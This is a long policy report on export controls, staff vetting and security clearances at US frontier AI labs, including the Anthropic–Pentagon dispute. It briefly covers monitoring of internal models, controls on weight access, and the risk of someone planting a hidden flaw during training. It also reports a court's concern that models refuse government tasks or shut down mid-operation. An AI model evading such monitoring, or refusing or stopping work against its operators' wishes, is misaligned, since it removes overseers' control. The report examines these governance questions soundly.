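A lab that needs a deemed-export licence under the EAR applies to BIS. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, 2026) explains that each application covers one foreign person and includes a CV, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. BIS can make approval conditional on the lab following a technology control plan.

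Employers can share some technology with employees from partner countries without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* defines a licence exception as permission to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. A French chip designer might qualify for one. No comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, and China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers.

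The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are less flexible about partner countries. In December 2025, the State Department finalised its exemption for approved users in Australia and the United Kingdom, but this probably wouldn't help a British researcher hired directly by a Californian lab.

Export rules treat a lab's American and foreign offices differently. Once BIS allows a London office to receive controlled technology, that office can sometimes share it with a permanent employee from a third country without another licence. The office must screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. These contacts include regular travel, business relationships, a home or a salary there, and recent or continuing contact with the country's nationals. The ITAR have a similar screening rule for foreign companies (Code of Federal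 Regulations, 2021).

A San Francisco office has no equivalent, so it would need a licence to show the same technology to the same Chinese employee, however carefully it had screened him.

The London route is open to fewer researchers than it seems, though. An employee with substantive contacts is presumed to be a risk unless BIS decides otherwise. Read literally, that test would cover a Chinese researcher who phones her parents in China every Sunday.

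### A control plan for a lab

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used technology control plans for decades to manage foreign employees' access. BIS looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and regular self-evaluation.

Khawam and Schnabel think every frontier lab should have one if its foreign staff might gain access to controlled information. They would apply stricter checks to employees who could do more damage.

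| What the employee can do | Checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models on hacking or on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | A review of substantive contacts as well |
| Copy raw weights or switch off safeguards | The most rigorous checks, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

For the most sensitive jobs, they suggest that labs borrow from the government's clearance guidelines, such as those on foreign influence and debts. The SL5 Task Force, which works on protecting AI from the most capable state attackers, takes a similar approach. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, according to Just Security.

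This seems like the right structure, but the middle group could be very large. Researchers at a frontier lab use unreleased models in their daily work, so a lab that reviewed everyone who queried one might have to review most of its technical staff. The lab could shrink the group by adding safeguards to the internal models that most people use and reserving the unrestricted versions for those who need them.

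An AI lab also needs different logs from an aerospace company's, which record who opened which drawing. A French researcher at a lab could ask an unrestricted internal model how to improve a missile's guidance and get controlled technical data that wasn't in any file, so a file log would show nothing wrong. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to record what employees ask their internal models and what the models answer. These records discourage misuse, help a lab catch violations and give it evidence if it decides to report one.

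The logs would contain any controlled answers the models gave, so the lab would have to encrypt them and limit who could read them. The security team would need staff who could lawfully see missile data. The team would also need software to do most of the reading, since AI agents can produce far more text than people can check.

Khawam and Schnabel accept that a lab may have to exclude some employees completely from work meant to draw weapons information out of a model, because nobody can be sure in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR or under the ITAR, which has a policy of denying licenses for China. A Chinese citizen might then be unable to run certain tests on nuclear weapons, but could still train the model, study its internal workings and build its products.

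Some labs began tightening staff checks before the government offered to help. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had stepped up vetting because of concerns about Chinese espionage. Labs rarely publish the details, so outsiders can't tell how closely this vetting matches the plan that Khawam and Schnabel describe.

### How many researchers are foreign?

Frontier labs employ a lot of foreign-born researchers, but they don't publish the numbers. The best figures cover the wider field.

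CSET estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security reports that the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other top conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also says that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That seems much too high for the whole field, so it may describe a smaller elite group.

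American AI labs can depend heavily on foreign-born researchers. When Meta set up its superintelligence lab in 2025, all 11 of the new researchers named in an internal memo were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The New York Times. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed up on 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there.

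None of these figures measures how many people a ban on foreign employees would remove. Someone who studied in Beijing in 2008 may have had an American passport for years. A lab must have far fewer foreign persons than immigrants, but the foreign persons would probably include many of the youngest researchers, who haven't had time to get green cards.

### The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic

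On 17 March 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, filed a court declaration defending the decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said the company employed many foreign nationals, including many from China. He considered this a security risk because Chinese law can require citizens to help the country's intelligence services.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered that the company's personnel go through the same government vetting required for access to classified information. According to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*, he added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff had done this kind of development work.

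Ramasamy's reply is a good answer for the classified work but a much weaker one for the underlying model. Chinese citizens can't get personnel clearances, so the government can't have cleared any who helped to train Claude. Someone who wanted to plant a hidden flaw or steal the weights might have a better chance during ordinary training than on a classified network.

Michael's argument about Chinese staff also can't by itself explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, because other leading labs recruit from the same pool. To show that Anthropic was riskier, the government would need evidence about what the company's foreign employees could access, or evidence that its security was weaker than other labs'.

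Neither of the two court rulings stops Anthropic from hiring foreigners. On 27 August, a federal court in California largely ruled for Anthropic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, finding that the defence secretary had reasonably judged Claude to be a supply-chain risk (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026).

### A proposed ban and an offer of help

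The Information reported that the administration had discussed barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. The industry objected, and President Trump left the idea out of his June executive order on AI. Anthropic's lockout later that month renewed fears of such a ban.

About a week before the letter to Anthropic, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing companies to protect the most advanced models. The memorandum lists help with vetting staff as one form of possible assistance.

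Government help with vetting could be valuable because a lab can check a recruit's CV and search public records, but it can't see whether an intelligence agency has linked the recruit's former supervisor to the Chinese military. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep sensitive information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access.

An employee might then lose their job without learning why. Someone with a common Chinese name could be confused with another person, and neither the employee nor the lab could spot the mistake. If the government offers this service, it should at least let people answer questions about the facts and ask someone else to review the result.

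The government can also affect the labs' workforce through visas. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI policy could lead officials to single it out, including through immigration measures against its personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). The prospectus doesn't describe any case in which an employee lost a visa for this reason. It separately lists limits on skilled immigration as a risk to hiring.

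### What employers may ask and refuse

A lab can't solve the problem by hiring only citizens, because federal immigration law forbids all but the smallest employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing. The law protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders. Green-card holders who wait too long to apply for citizenship can lose this protection, but they are still not foreign persons under export law.

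An employer can require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract demands it. A lab can therefore reserve a job for citizens if the job needs a personnel clearance. Export controls don't justify the same restriction, because they let refugees and green-card holders see everything that citizens may see. The Bureau of Industry and Security points out that the EAR limit what a company shows its employees and don't regulate hiring.

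Visa holders have less protection because the ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't cover them, so a lab can decide not to hire or sponsor them. But civil rights law also forbids discrimination by national origin. A lab that hired visa holders from France and rejected all those from China would be taking a serious legal risk. The law makes an exception for jobs with national security requirements that an applicant can't meet. That exception might cover a missile project, but it would be hard to apply to a consumer chatbot.

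Checking employees for export-control purposes can itself create legal trouble. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of combining its export checks with its checks that new employees may work in the United States, and of demanding unnecessary documents from some immigrants. A lab should do the two checks separately.

In the most prominent test of these rules, the Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and had refused to hire them. According to the department, SpaceX had wrongly claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. SpaceX denied discriminating and challenged the constitutionality of the proceedings, which a federal judge in Texas put on hold.

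The department dropped the case in February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office and while Elon Musk was advising him. No court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law, and the law hasn't changed. Another lab would be unwise to treat the outcome as permission to turn refugees away, especially since a later administration could bring a case against a different company.

California law also complicates screening for labs based there. If an employer pays an outside firm for an "investigative consumer report" on someone, it must explain the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and let them ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate.

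Lyons has a point about secret sources, but the same rules help an honest applicant correct a false report. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures only for a few sensitive AI jobs. That would be easier to justify than exempting a whole lab.

### SpaceX and xAI

The February 2026 merger put xAI's researchers inside SpaceX, which handles ITAR technical data every day. Rockets and many spacecraft fall under strict export controls, so SpaceX can't freely show their designs to foreign staff. Its job advertisements have long required applicants to be US citizens, green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum, or to be able to get government authorisation.

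The merger didn't extend the ITAR to everything xAI does. A Chinese citizen on a visa can still train Grok, xAI's model, if the work involves no rocket data. The restrictions depend on the information involved, so a foreign employee of a rocket company is in the same legal position as one at a software company until someone gives them access to something controlled.

Keeping the two businesses' information separate is hard. If they share a network, SpaceX needs authorisation before it gives a foreign xAI engineer a password that could open rocket drawings. Shared offices, chat channels and meetings are risky for similar reasons. SpaceX might decide it is cheaper to apply its own hiring standard to xAI, which would exclude most foreigners without green cards.

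Foreign researchers at xAI could also gain access to the data through Grok if SpaceX trained the model on it, and SpaceX has an obvious reason to want a model that understands its rockets. Like the Texas lab with its missile drawings, SpaceX would then have to train a separate copy for authorised staff, or risk having to bar xAI's foreign researchers from working on Grok.

### Spies and lost researchers

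The risk of espionage is real. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while working with Chinese technology companies. A colleague once scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make him appear to be there when he was in China.

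The case is stronger evidence for closer checks on staff than for a ban on foreign researchers. Better monitoring of file transfers, travel and outside jobs might have caught him much earlier. A nationality rule would have kept him out, but it would also have excluded thousands of people who stole nothing, and it wouldn't have stopped a citizen who needed money.

People who favour a ban can reply that one theft of a frontier model's weights could cancel out years of work by honest researchers. They also have a good point that ordinary vetting cannot detect pressure that begins after hiring. A Chinese employee might be completely loyal to the lab when it hires her, then receive a threat against her parents five years later.

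But citizenship is a poor substitute for looking at someone's actual ties. A ban on foreign persons would exclude a Canadian with no connection to China, but not the many green-card holders and naturalised citizens who have parents there.

A ban could also give China some of the researchers it most wants. Beijing has programmes to recruit leading scientists, including foreigners with no Chinese background. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech. It stripped him of his clearance in 1950 because of suspected communist ties and deported him in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. One case is not enough to estimate how many AI researchers would leave, but a country can lose a great deal by pushing out even a few exceptional people.

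The arguments seem to favour strict limits on a few jobs and open hiring for the rest. That would change if almost everyone on a training team needed to be able to copy the weights, because a lab could then protect them only by excluding many people. Labs can avoid much of that problem by letting researchers run experiments on weights they can't download and by requiring two people to approve any transfer, measures that also protect against theft by Americans.

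## How much independence would a lab lose?

A lab could do classified work and keep nearly all of its independence if it kept the classified information away from its main model and most of its staff. A facility clearance gives the government a lot of power over how a company protects secrets, some power over who runs it, and very little over what it researches or sells. How many people and decisions this power affects depends on where the lab draws the boundary around its classified work.

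### Three ways to draw the boundary

A hypothetical American lab has 4,000 employees: 2,400 US citizens, 400 green-card holders or refugees, and 1,200 foreign persons under export law. A French investment firm owns 12% of the lab and has a board seat. An intelligence agency wants to use the lab's model on Top Secret reports, and the project needs 150 people who can see those reports.

The lab could leave the project to a partner that already has a clearance, set up a subsidiary to do it, or get a clearance for the whole company.

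| | Partner hosts the model | Cleared subsidiary | Whole company cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff who need a clearance | None | About 155 | About 160 |
| Who loses access | Nobody loses existing work | Nobody loses existing work, but the 1,600 non-citizens can't join the project | The same |
| Board decisions that need government approval | None | The subsidiary's outside director and its security plans | The lab's own outside director and security plans |
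| Research | The lab gets back only unclassified feedback | The parent can share its research with the subsidiary, which can return only unclassified results | Staff share everything except the classified work |

In the first arrangement, the lab gives a copy of its weights to a cleared cloud company or defence contractor, which runs the model on a classified network and supplies the 150 people. If nobody at the lab can see the prompts or answers, nobody there needs a clearance, and DCSA has no reason to examine the French firm.

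Claude reached Pentagon users in a similar way. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only supplies the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change a model or shut it down after delivery. Software on the government version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

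This arrangement doesn't change how the lab is organised, but the lab knows little about what its model is doing. It can set limits on use in the contract, but it can't check whether anyone follows them. When the model fails, the lab's engineers can't look at the prompt that caused the failure. This is presumably one reason Anthropic also got its own facility clearance.

The lab is more involved if it sets up a subsidiary. The 150 people move to the new company, which also needs a few cleared officials of its own. If DCSA lets the subsidiary exclude its parent from access to classified information, the lab's chief executive might not need a clearance.

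The French firm's board seat would probably still lead to a security control agreement. DCSA might let the lab put the required outside director on the subsidiary's board and leave the parent's board unchanged.

The parent can send the subsidiary new models and research at any time. The subsidiary could tell the parent that the model performs poorly on very long documents, if that fact is unclassified, but it couldn't send back a model it had trained on the agency's reports.

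If the parent is excluded, its staff can't see classified information, even if they hold personal clearances, because their employer must be cleared too. The parent's best expert on model failures would have to join the subsidiary or give advice without seeing the failure. The exclusion could also be hard to justify. The subsidiary's board must affirm that the parent can't adversely affect its classified contracts, yet the parent trains every model the subsidiary uses and probably pays for its computers. DCSA might want a binding promise that the parent will keep providing the models and paying for the computers.

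If the whole company gets the clearance instead of a subsidiary, the number of cleared people hardly changes, because the rules forbid the lab to clear staff who don't need it. The main difference is in the lab's leadership. Its chief executive probably needs a clearance, and the outside director joins the board that decides which models to train and when to release them. That director has only one vote, but DCSA has to approve who holds the seat. DCSA's inspectors could also visit the whole lab.

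The 1,200 foreign persons can still train the general model under all three arrangements. The lab's choice of training data affects them much more than which company holds the clearance.

### If the main model learns secrets

If the lab trained its main model on the Top Secret reports, the weights would presumably become Top Secret too. The 1,600 non-citizens, who are 40% of the staff, couldn't work with them. The 2,400 citizens would need clearances to do so, and some would fail to get one. The lab also couldn't offer the model to the public.

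Unclassified missile drawings would reduce the lab's independence less. Even if the drawings brought the weights under the ITAR, only the 1,200 foreign persons would need authorisation to see the weights.

A lab with commercial customers would be very unlikely to accept either result. Instead, it would make a separate copy of the model for the classified work, and repeat this for each new model. According to the California court's order, engineers can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers then test. The classified copy might therefore be a version or two behind the public one, which could tempt both sides to merge the two versions.

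### Google's subsidiary

Google set up Google Public Sector in June 2022 as a subsidiary that sells its cloud and AI products to American governments, schools and universities. It has its own chief executive, and in 2025 it won a $200 million AI agreement with the Pentagon. Outsiders can't easily tell which Google company holds a facility clearance. The subsidiary does a lot of unclassified business, so handling classified information can't be its only purpose.

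Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, benefits from the separation. Its head office is in London, and a London office can't hold a facility clearance, but DeepMind can still develop a model that an American subsidiary sells to the Pentagon. Most of its researchers never have to deal with DCSA.

A subsidiary doesn't decide its parent's policies. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That decision applied to the whole company. A customer who wants Google to change its rules will put pressure on Google's leaders, whether Google or a subsidiary signs the contract.

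### What the government can and can't make a cleared lab do

Cleared status gives the government several ways to influence a lab:

- It decides whether the lab can compete for classified contracts at all.
- It can inspect the lab's premises, interview its staff and order it to fix security problems.
- It can refuse or withdraw a chief executive's personnel clearance, which could force the lab to choose between its leader and its classified work.
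- If the lab has an agreement to limit foreign influence, DCSA approves the outside directors and the plans that separate the lab from its foreign owner.
- It can invalidate the lab's clearance, which stops it from winning new classified work.

How much these powers constrain a lab depends on how much it needs classified contracts. A lab that earns 1% of its income from these contracts can give them up, but a company that earns 70% of its income from them can't afford to lose its clearance.

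A clearance doesn't let the government choose the lab's research projects, decide when it releases a model, or set the rules for its ordinary customers. A contract can give the government some of these powers over the work it covers, but only if the lab signs it. DCSA also can't order the owners to sell. It can declare the lab ineligible for a clearance until a foreign owner gives up some power, but the owners can decide that the contracts aren't worth it.

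The government has stronger powers that don't depend on a clearance. The Commerce Department used export law to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, and the president can block a foreign investment on CFIUS's advice. A lab that refused all classified work to protect its independence would still be subject to both powers.

### Protecting managers from their owners

Limits on foreign influence can give a lab's managers more independence. Suppose a foreign technology group owns 60% of a lab and wants to release a new model quickly, but the managers think the model is unsafe. Normally the owner could replace the board, and the new board could replace the managers. Under a proxy agreement, American proxy holders would cast the owner's votes, so the owner couldn't replace the board.

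A founder who has fallen out with a foreign owner might therefore welcome the agreement. The effect is weaker under a special security agreement, because the owner keeps a minority of the board seats.

This protection has limits. The owner can refuse to pay for the next training run, which could hurt a frontier lab more than losing a vote. The agreement also doesn't limit the influence of American shareholders, who hold most of the power at the leading labs. DCSA approves proxy holders because it trusts them to protect secrets, and they might care less than the owner does about whether a model is safe for the public.

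### Anthropic refuses two uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of how much power a clearance gives the government. Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. After 18 months of vetting, DCSA granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while both limits were in force.

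In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. It defended one by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and the other by arguing that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since Hegseth could not consistently call Claude both essential and too dangerous to use.

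Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had written the four-page memo that justified it. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

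Anthropic still had its clearance on 9 March, according to the complaint it filed that day, and the August ruling doesn't mention a later withdrawal. The Pentagon therefore still allowed the company to hold classified information while banning its product as a security risk.

DCSA mainly assesses whether a company will protect classified information, while the Pentagon's complaint was that Claude might not do what a commander wanted. A company could keep secrets well and still sell a product that the military doesn't trust. The clearance gave the government little leverage over Anthropic's rules, so officials had to use other laws to punish the refusal.

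### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review decisions under the broader of the two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 Pentagon procurement law, now 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
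| Who can be the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is openly limiting a product's use a risk? | No, the law is about covert sabotage | It can be, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it in advance | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

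In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and broken the procurement law. The Pentagon's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who ran a different office, did it while negotiating with the company. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered a milder step.

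By the summer the government had also stopped defending Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

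The D.C. Circuit split two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. One incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had given it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

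A dispute over a military operation abroad also worried the majority. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. Media reports in the court record, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), link the dispute to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude. A lab that can't see how its customers use its model might naturally ask such questions, but this question made the Pentagon doubt Anthropic as a supplier.

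The main legal disagreement is about the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to "deny" its function. The majority read this to include a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, even openly and for good reasons. Anthropic had said it has no remote "kill switch", but Bot Mutiny reports the majority's answer that each new version brings new training and that the Pentagon can't use an old model forever.

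Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deception and sabotage and didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking a designation.

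Henderson's reading seems better. Nearly every software licence limits what the customer may do, and on the majority's reading, an official could treat almost any of those limits as a security risk if the supplier had a way to enforce it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, raises a similar concern about contractors' freedom to set terms. The concern is reasonable, though CCIA speaks for companies that want that freedom.

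The majority has a better case on the practical question. A commander can't stop mid-battle to find out whether a model will refuse an order. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail. That risk is a very good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude for some jobs, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using it on any Pentagon job, including those unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

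### Where the case stands

The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves Claude excluded from the Pentagon's systems, whether the Pentagon or a contractor would use it. Lin's ruling, which also remains in force, blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. A defence company can therefore use Claude for its own accounts, but not in a system it runs for the Pentagon.

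On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are limited evidence, and full appeals courts reject nearly all such requests. But the split vote and the conflict with Lin's findings make this request stronger than most.

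The government had already appealed Lin's earlier order from March, which temporarily blocked its actions. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Supreme Court may eventually have to settle the matter.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers if they all took effect. It estimated a total loss for 2026 of several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from the plaintiff, and Lin's orders prevented much of the damage. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the vast majority of customers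 were unaffected.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, and in 2026 it raised $65 billion in a single funding round. The government also wanted its Mythos model. In April, while the designation was in dispute, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

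A smaller lab might not have had that choice. If half its revenue came from defence contractors, the threat alone would probably have made it give in. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic.

### State control or ordinary contracting?

Some people expect classified work to lead to state control of frontier AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would have some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the labs might formally stay private and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He wanted this to happen, but people who fear it can make the same argument.

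On this view, each step makes the next one easier. A lab gets clearances for a few engineers, then for its chief executive, then trains a special model on classified data. Its leaders get used to asking what the Pentagon will think. A chief executive whose clearance is under review may hesitate to criticise the officials who will decide it. The most important decisions may move into classified meetings that most employees, and some directors, can't attend.

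The opposing view is that a clearance is a routine condition of selling to a particular customer. DCSA doesn't tell the thousands of companies it oversees what to invent. Amazon and Microsoft run classified cloud services and still sell to almost everyone else. DCSA very rarely revokes a clearance, which is evidence against the idea that it uses clearances to control companies.

The second view is more accurate about clearances, at least while classified work is a small part of a lab's business. Anthropic's case supports it, because a cleared company refused a direct demand from the defence secretary and kept its rules. But those who fear state control are right that the government can put enormous pressure on a lab. They should probably worry more about the 2018 procurement law, export letters and the Defense Production Act than about clearances, because a lab that refuses a clearance is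 still exposed to all three.

That judgement would change if a lab came to depend on the government for its income. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government, so it can hardly refuse the government's requests, even where its contracts allow it to. A frontier lab could be in a similar position if its commercial revenue collapsed, or if it needed the government to pay for its next data centre.

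## Would these rules make labs less open?

The rules would probably make the leading labs only a little less open to the public, because they already keep their best weights and most of their training methods secret for commercial reasons. The rules would do more to limit what labs share with foreign staff, university partners and outside testers.

### How open are the labs now?

In 2017, Google published the design that today's language models use. It patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it, an AI ethicist recalls in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article from a Chinese science newspaper. A drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, but an AI company that publishes usually gets little in return.

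The leading labs now disclose much less than they used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, amount of data or training time for some of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they tell the public about their data, computing power, models and users. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The 2025 index also changed many of the questions and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. But IBM scored 95, so it is possible for a company to disclose far more than the average.

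An article by 许 describes a study of 317 AI companies that were each valued at over $1 billion while private. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where labs announce a lot of their work, so it makes labs look more secretive than they are.

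Labs still publish safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. But Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

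Most of this secrecy has little to do with clearances or export licences. The transparency scores fell before the June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos, and fell most at Mistral, a French company.

### Four kinds of openness

| Kind of openness | What restricts it | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Classified contracts, and the ITAR for work on weapons | Papers on general AI methods |
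| Releasing weights | Classified or ITAR-controlled training data, or adapting the model for a weapon | Ordinary weights |
| Working with universities and foreign offices | Export licences for controlled technology that isn't public | Joint work on published or uncontrolled material |
| Sharing inside the company | The need-to-know rule for secrets, and the deemed-export rule for foreign staff | Nearly all ordinary research |

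A cleared lab can publish a paper on a general training method without asking DCSA. But it needs the government's approval to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract. Suppose that while working on an intelligence project, its engineers discover that the model invents sources when it reads very long documents. Other labs would benefit from knowing this, but the lab might have to reproduce the problem on public documents before it could safely write about it. Some employees would also have a personal duty to submit their writing for review.

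For civilian technology, export law slightly favours publication, because the EAR don't cover published information. A lab has to consider who may see a method only if it keeps the method secret.

No current rule stops a lab from publishing an ordinary model's weights. The January 2025 control on closed weights exempted open ones because BIS judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks, according to a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary safety review of new models also appears to leave out open weights. A lab that publishes its weights may therefore get less scrutiny than one that keeps them on its own servers, even though no one can take weights back once they are published.

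The labs disagree about open weights. OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter on the subject in August 2026, while Anthropic and Amazon did not, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. A company gives up much less by signing a letter than by giving away a frontier model, so the signatures are weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google will release.

If a lab insists on keeping the results of a university project secret for commercial reasons, the project may lose the export rules' exclusion for fundamental research. Foreign students could then need a licence to see any controlled technology in it. A lab that wants a clearance must also report its foreign academic partnerships on the SF 328. Neither requirement forbids the partnership, but a university may decide that the paperwork isn't worth it.

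A London office can currently receive ordinary weights and code without a licence. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June could suddenly end that access, and would shut out foreign testers as well as foreign colleagues. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, argues that outside testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated. It also predicts that such orders will push other countries towards open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

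The rules could change a lab's daily work most by restricting what employees share with each other. The need-to-know rule would stop a classified project's team from showing its files to colleagues, even those who trained the original model. A lab can limit this problem, but not eliminate it, by using a separate team and a separate copy of the model.

### What happened to satellites

Critics of export controls cite commercial satellites more than any other example. Most were under the ITAR until 1996, when the government moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules. That year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, allegedly helped China work out why its rockets were failing, and officials feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. The government fined both companies heavily, and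 Congress put satellites back under the ITAR from 1999 (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*).

American manufacturers' share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue then fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to a 2007 government study summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reports that the think tank CSIS estimated a fall from 83% before 1999 to 50%, while the French manufacturer Alcatel doubled its share to more than 20%. European companies advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, built without American parts that would need a licence.

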